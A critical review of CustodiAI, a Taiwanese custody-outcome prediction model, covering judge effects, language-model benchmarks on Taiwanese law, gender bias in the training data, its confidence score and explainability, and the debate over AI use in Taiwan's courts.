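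Juan and colleagues report no tests on descriptions written by parents or on rulings after 2017. Medvedeva and McBride recommend collecting information on pending cases and waiting for the judgments. For CustodiAI, that would mean asking parents to describe their dispute when they file, storing the forecast, and later comparing it with the ruling.

### Whether the judge matters

CustodiAI does not distinguish between judges, although parents do, and lawyers often have a view on how a particular judge decides. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, tested whether individual judges decide differently, using 18,937 decisions of French appeal courts about where a child should live after the parents separate. The mix of outcomes resembles Taiwan's. In the French decisions, 67.3 per cent of the children went to live with their mothers, 22.3 per cent with their fathers, and 10.5 per cent alternated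 between the two.

A language model first turned each ruling into a table of simple facts, such as what each parent asked for, whether a parent had an addiction, and who lived near the school. Zambrano then trained a separate model for each of the 13 judges with more than 300 decisions, and a general model on 11,975 decisions by the other judges. The best single-judge model had an average F1-score of 92.85 per cent, against 82.63 per cent for the best general model, though the general model was trained on far more cases.

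Zambrano took this as evidence that the judge's identity affects the outcome, but the full results are more mixed. With one type of algorithm, all 13 judges' own models predicted their decisions better than the general model did. With each of the other two types, only nine did. The score of 92.85 is based on 63 test decisions, and when Zambrano balanced the training data differently, the general model did better on that judge's decisions, scoring 88.59 against 86.54. Judges also sit in different cities and may receive different kinds of case, so a judge's own model may partly reflect the court where the judge sits.

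The study was designed to use only facts that people could know before the judgment. But the language model extracted these facts from the judgments themselves, and some of them, such as whether a parent is fit, are conclusions that a court may have to reach. The study therefore falls between categorisation and forecasting.

Its clearest finding is that the parents' requests and the child's wishes accounted for 58.6 per cent of the general model's decisions by one measure. Removing them cut the model's F1-score from 0.79 to 0.61. Zambrano had expected them to matter, because French judges may not go beyond what the parties ask for. CustodiAI covers only disputes in which both parents want custody, but its 13 factors do not record whether either parent would accept joint custody. Parents know this before the ruling, and including it might help with the outcome that CustodiAI predicts least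 well.

A Taiwanese version of the French experiment would need many more rulings, since 529 spread over all the courts are too few to model individual judges. In France, reusing judges' names to analyse or predict their decisions is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, so Zambrano replaced the names with dictionary words before linking them to outcomes.

### Large language models on Taiwanese law

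BERT is now an old model. Current language models can read whole rulings at once and answer legal questions without special training. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *TW-LegalBench*, tested 13 of them on Taiwanese law. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, correctly answered 81.0 per cent of 16,493 multiple-choice questions from official examinations, and did about as well on civil law, which covers custody. On essay questions, five models scored above the pass mark for lawyers, but none reached the much higher mark for judges and prosecutors. Two of the 13, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded all the essays, including their own, and each score was the average of their marks.

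The benchmark also tests the prediction of judgments, but only in criminal cases. Chen and colleagues gave the models the facts from 535 judgments, five for each of 107 offences, and asked for the sentence and the relevant articles of law. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came within three months of the actual prison term in about half the cases. A much smaller model trained on Taiwanese text did so in 57 per cent, although it had done badly in the examinations. Chen and colleagues suspect that it had memorised court judgments. Every model gave the right articles in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. The newest model tested dates from December 2025, so today's best models would probably score higher.

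Nobody appears to have run a comparable test on custody. ISST was designed to overcome obstacles such as the 512-token limit and the small number of examples, which would matter much less to a current model. But the facts in the criminal test also came from finished judgments, and the models may have seen some of them in training. The 529 custody rulings have been public for years, so a language model could do well on them from memory. A sound test would need recent disputes, described by the parents before the judge ruled.

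## Gender bias, explanation and the debate over AI in court, 2023 to 2026

In the 529 disputes behind CustodiAI, judges gave sole custody to mothers far more often than to fathers, so a model trained on these rulings could learn to favour mothers. Juan and colleagues saw this as an ethical problem to resolve before offering the system to the public. They report that fathers filed 42.34 per cent of the cases and mothers 57.66 per cent, and that 19.64 per cent of fathers and 68.20 per cent of mothers won sole custody. The last two percentages match the case totals only if they are success rates among the parents who filed (44 of 224 fathers and 208 of 305 mothers).

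### Swapping the two sides

The team called the parties "plaintiff" and "defendant" and left their sex out of the training labels. But most plaintiffs were mothers, which largely explains why plaintiffs won 252 of the 436 sole-custody cases. A model could therefore learn to favour whoever filed, which would help a mother who sued first and harm one who did not.

To remove this pattern, the team added copies of the sole-custody cases with the sides exchanged. In a copy, the passages that favoured the plaintiff favour the defendant, and the outcome changes sides too. If the team copied each case once, the counts changed as follows:

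| Winner of sole custody | Original rulings | With swapped copies |
|---|---|---|
| Mother, as plaintiff | 208 | 344 |
| Mother, as defendant | 136 | 344 |
| Father, as plaintiff | 44 | 92 |
| Father, as defendant | 48 | 92 |
| Total | 436 | 872 |

Plaintiffs and defendants now win equally often, so who filed the case no longer helps the model predict the winner. Juan and colleagues call the enlarged dataset gender-balanced, but it is balanced only in that half the plaintiffs are now mothers. Each copy has the same winning parent as the original, so mothers still win 79 per cent of the sole-custody cases.

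The swap may also lead the model to underestimate the chance of joint custody. The 93 joint custody cases made up 17.6 per cent of the original data, but if the team copied only the sole-custody cases, their share fell to 9.6 per cent. Juan and colleagues mention no correction for this.

The text can still reveal a parent's sex. A mention of pregnancy identifies the mother, whether she is the plaintiff or the defendant. Chinese also has different words for a mother's parents and a father's parents, so a sentence about a grandmother's help often shows which parent it concerns. BERT could learn to associate such words with winning, because the parents they describe still win as often as before.

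Caregiving is a harder problem because mothers are more often the primary caregivers. A model that gives weight to caregiving will therefore favour mothers on average, even if it cannot tell which parent is the mother. This is defensible if children benefit from staying with the parent who has looked after them, but less so if judges demand more of a father before they accept that he was the main carer. The labels follow the judge's findings, as in Huang and Shao's data, so swapping the sides does not remove any such double standard.

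It is not obvious that a forecasting tool should remove this kind of bias. If judges do favour mothers on equal facts, removing the bias from the model will make it overestimate fathers' chances, and a father who trusts it may go to court and lose. Leaving the bias in will make the forecasts more accurate, but will also carry it into private negotiations. Juan and colleagues want the system to be accurate and fair, but do not discuss what to do when these aims conflict.

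They state that the balanced model keeps its accuracy but give no figures. Their main results probably come from the model before balancing. If so, the public demonstration runs on a version with no published test results. They also give no error rates by gender. A simple check would be to compare how often the model fails to predict a father's win with how often it fails to predict a mother's, though the result would be rough because only 92 fathers won sole custody. Another would be to swap every gendered word in a case and see whether the forecast changes. The team had recorded which parent filed, so it could have done both.

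### What the confidence score measures

CustodiAI gives a confidence score with each forecast. The team trained five versions of the model from different random starting points. The system makes small changes to the words of the user's text 100 times and runs each version on the results, which gives 500 predictions. It then calculates their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread around their average, and converts it into a score:

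confidence = e^(−5 × standard deviation)

| Standard deviation | Confidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 90% | High |
| 0.05 | 78% | Border of high and moderate |
| 0.12 | 55% | Moderate |
| 0.24 | 30% | Border of moderate and low |
| 0.30 | 22% | Low |

Juan and colleagues found that when the model gave one outcome a probability above 80 per cent, the standard deviation was usually below 0.05. When no outcome reached 50 per cent, it was above 0.24. They suggest that users in such cases add information or ignore the forecast. The site also shows the 500 predictions as a violin plot, a chart that is widest where most of the predictions fall. This is better than the 2019 website's single percentage for each outcome, because parents can see when a forecast is unstable.

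The team chose the multiplier 5 to make differences between cases easier to see. With a multiplier of 10, the same forecast would have a confidence of 61 per cent instead of 78, so a confidence of 78 per cent does not mean that 78 per cent of such forecasts are right. The borders between the labels are the first and third quartiles of the standard deviations in the test data, so about a quarter of the test cases had to be labelled "high" and a quarter "low", however accurate the model was.

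The score measures how stable a forecast is when the wording and the starting point change. All five versions learned from the same rulings, so they can agree and still be wrong. A parent who confidently describes a bond with the child that a social worker would dispute may get a high-scoring forecast. Only a calibration test could show how often high-scoring forecasts are right.

### How far the system explains itself

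Juan and colleagues say that the 13 custody factors make the model easier for the public to understand. The factors are part of the input and show users what kinds of circumstances the system considers, but the paper describes no output that shows how much each factor contributed to a forecast. Huang and Shao's 2019 model did provide such a breakdown.

Users can partly make up for this by changing an entry and running the forecast again. If a mother deletes the sentence about her own mother's help and her chance falls from 72 to 66 per cent, the sentence had added about six points in her case. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. Testing this way is slow when there are many entries, and a small change in the forecast may come from the wording instead of the fact. Two facts may also matter only together. The site could run the test automatically by removing each factor in turn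 and listing the results.

In *AI 可解釋性的法學意義及其實踐* ("The legal meaning of AI explainability and its practice"), Sieh-Chuen Huang (2023), the law scholar behind the earlier custody studies, examines how much explanation the law should require. Huang distinguishes person-centred explanations from model-centred ones. Person-centred explanations describe how the system treated similar people, or what change would have altered a person's result. Model-centred explanations cover the model's purpose, type, training data and performance. Huang expects judges to want mainly model-centred explanations, and the parties and their lawyers to want mainly person-centred ones.

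Huang would not require developers to publish source code or the weight of every factor, because most people could not use this information and it may be a trade secret. Huang also rejects the common technique of building a simple model to explain a complex one. If the simple model matched the complex one exactly, people could use the simple one instead. The two therefore differ, and the people affected may not notice where.

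Huang adopts seven questions from earlier research on explainable AI as a practical test. CustodiAI does fairly well on some of them:

| Question | What CustodiAI offers |
|---|---|
| Why did the model give this result? | Probabilities beside the user's entries, but no link between them |
| Why not a different result? | Users can change an entry and compare |
| In which cases is the model reliable? | Published F1-scores for each outcome, lowest for joint custody |
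| Is there a confidence score? | Yes |
| Under what conditions can one trust the result? | Advice on uncertain forecasts and a warning about text by lay users |
| Which factor had the most influence? | No answer |
| How can one correct errors? | No answer |

Being unable to tell which factors influenced a forecast matters most to parents, who need to know what it is based on before they can dispute it. Huang had faced the same choice between accuracy and explanation. On the hand-coded custody data, a neural network was 98.8 per cent accurate, compared with 95.2 per cent for the decision tree, but Huang could not tell from the network which factor mattered most.

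Courts abroad have also focused on whether people can check a result. Huang describes a case in Houston, where a school district used a company's secret algorithm to evaluate teachers and dismiss those with poor scores. In 2017 a federal court let the teachers' due process claim proceed because they had no way to verify their scores. It did not order the company to reveal its trade secrets. If the method was unfair, the district would have to evaluate its teachers in another way.

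Huang thinks AI systems should be explained in more detail when they could do more harm, and in the most detail when public authorities use them. The same model would face a lower standard on a voluntary website for parents than in a judge's office. If a court used a custody predictor, Huang would require its makers to describe every step from collecting the rulings to testing the model.

### AI in the courts

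Taiwan's courts were already introducing AI for criminal cases. In February 2023 the Judicial Yuan launched a sentencing information system that uses machine learning to label the circumstances in past rulings that made a sentence heavier or lighter. One aim was to help citizen judges, members of the public who sit with professional judges. Huang pointed out that a wrong label could mislead them. If the system recorded a victim's refusal to forgive as a point in the offender's favour, the old case would look like a reason for leniency.

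That August the Judicial Yuan announced a system to draft rulings on drunk driving and assisting fraud. Wu and Chung reported in the *Taipei Times* article *Courts to trial AI to draft rulings* that Chunghwa Telecom had helped develop it, using rulings from 1996 to 2021, and that it was meant to reduce judges' paperwork and overtime. The national bar association and the Judicial Reform Foundation, among others, objected in September that the system went beyond organising material and could influence decisions. The Judicial Yuan replied that judges would find the facts themselves, and that the system would draft the legal part only after a judge had decided to convict.

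Huang thought the critics were late to object, because the sentencing system already raised the same problem. Generative AI had drawn their attention, but a wrong label in a database can also affect a judgment. Huang argued that the Judicial Yuan had a duty to publish, for both systems, an outline of the training data, the type of model, its most important factors and its performance.

A more basic dispute is whether a machine could properly decide a case at all. Chiu Wen-tsong, a legal scholar at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, addresses this in *智慧政府資料驅動決策的法治挑戰* (2025) ("Data-driven decisions in smart government and the rule of law"). The article covers decisions that a public authority fully automates and excludes tools that only assist officials. Chiu is responding to another Taiwanese scholar, Chen Hung-Ju (陳弘儒), who had argued that legal AI cannot interpret a law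 by its purpose, and that it cannot take over decisions without undermining the rule of law.

Chiu tested the first claim on GPT-3.5 with well-known legal puzzles. In one, Chiu asked whether someone could park a tank in a park that bans vehicles. The model's answer included objections based on the purpose of the rule: the tank might frighten visitors and damage the ground. GPT-3.5 also failed a primary-school sum about apples three times, so Chiu did not conclude that it could replace a lawyer. But the test weakens the claim that machines can never produce legal reasoning of this kind.

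Chiu then separates systems that discover correlations from systems that imitate legal reasoning by learning from what lawyers and judges have written. Chiu would allow an imitating system to decide cases if a statute authorises it, if tests have shown that it performs as well as a qualified person, and if people keep the final say on appeals. Judges are expected to give legal reasons for a decision, not to explain how their brains reached it, and Chiu would hold the machine to the same standard. Human review is necessary because an imitating system copies the biases of past rulings and cannot break with precedent when the law needs to change.

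A correlation system searches for patterns that predict an outcome, whether or not anyone understands them. In Chiu's example, a bank finds that people who buy protective pads for their furniture tend to repay their loans. If the bank then refuses loans to customers who have not bought pads, the correlation works as a secret rule. Publishing the rule would defeat its purpose, because applicants would buy pads just to qualify. When a public authority works this way, it cannot give people proper reasons for its decisions, and it makes rules without a democratic process.

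CustodiAI is closer to the imitating kind, because it learned from judges' decisions. A correlation system for custody would instead use data on how children fare after a divorce to find what predicts that they will do well. CustodiAI predicts which parent is likely to win but cannot write the reasons a judge would give, so it would fail Chiu's test if a court used it to decide cases.

Chiu also explains why equality law would do little about the caregiving problem. Courts generally accept a neutral criterion that puts one group at a disadvantage if it serves a legitimate aim and is rationally connected to that aim. The primary caregiver factor would probably meet this test, even though it favours mothers.

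In *人工智慧時代的司法韌性* ("Judicial resilience in the age of AI"), Su (2026), a law scholar at National Taiwan University, instead separates technology that gives courts a better tool from technology that forces them to reconsider constitutional principles. Su Kai-ping places the AI in the second-generation sentencing information system in the latter group because it may conflict with due process and the right to a court hearing, with equality, and with the rule that a punishment must fit the crime. Su urges courts to be especially careful with such technology but does not reject it outright. The rule on punishment has no equivalent in custody law, but due process, the right to a hearing and equality would matter if judges consulted a predictor that neither parent could question.

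The Judicial Yuan's current guidelines leave little room for that. They define AI as a tool to assist trials, limited to finding material, summarising it and making procedures more efficient, according to *正確使用AI 司法機關推模型指引規範* (Central News Agency, 2026). Judges must assess the evidence, find the facts, apply the law and decide sentences themselves. A forecast of who should get custody does not fit any of the permitted uses.

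Parents are freer to use AI, and the courts have begun to see the results. A senior prosecutor told the agency that some people now file complaints that run to dozens of pages, look professional and cite irrelevant laws. 黃翊婷 (2026) reported in *桃園法官吐槽「不要問AI」 427字建議原告找活的律師* that a Taoyuan judge advised a landowner in July 2026 to consult a living, licensed lawyer and not to ask AI or use it to write an appeal.

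The Taichung District Court's advice desk handled 115,601 requests in 2025, but it explains only procedure. It does not estimate anyone's chances, and it refers people with legal questions to lawyers at the court. A custody predictor does offer such an estimate, so there may well be demand for it, but its users would have no official source to compare it with.

### Wang's position and the rulings database

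Lin's known remarks about the project date from its 2019 launch and concern settlement between parents, not the work of judges. Wang gives the clearest account of his view of AI's role alongside legal professionals in a July 2026 blog post, *為量化法實證研究添加一個工具* ("Adding a tool for quantitative empirical legal research"). The post introduces a database that Wang's group at NTHU built from the Judicial Yuan's open data.

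The test version covers about 2 million criminal, 1.5 million civil and 500,000 family rulings from district courts. The post gives the period as 2019 to 2025 in one place and 2014 to 2025 in another. Users can combine filters, see the results as charts, and download links to the full rulings. The developer was Lin Yun-diao (林雲貂), a doctoral candidate who had helped annotate the rulings for CustodiAI and has built several legal tools with AI coding software. Two law professors at NTHU advised on the project.

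Wang writes that the database describes patterns in the rulings without evaluating them. In Wang's account, the developers' role is to make the data easier to see and analyse, while legal researchers and practitioners must decide what the patterns mean and whether they are reasonable. The group's AI tools for psychologists follow a similar principle. In *AI科技於青少年心理健康領域的應用 (Part III)* (2026), Wang presents one of them as a discussion partner that does not diagnose clients or choose their treatment.

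This role is more modest than CustodiAI's, because a forecast draws a conclusion about a particular family. But description also depends on choices. For example, a chart of custody outcomes by gender would mislead many readers unless they could also filter by caregiver. The current categories mostly follow the Judicial Yuan's own data, which Wang considers reliable. The group may later add AI-generated labels, and users would then need to know how often those labels are wrong, as Huang argued about the sentencing system.

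Wang wants to open the database to everyone so that judges, prosecutors, lawyers, students and the public can examine the rulings themselves, not just the few people with the technology and money to do so. Wang argues that legal scholars in Taiwan mostly study how to interpret the law, and few can process thousands of rulings. Computer scientists can, but they tend to care more about improving their models than about questions that matter to lawyers. Wang thinks quantitative legal research in Taiwan may need lower barriers to entry more than advanced technology.
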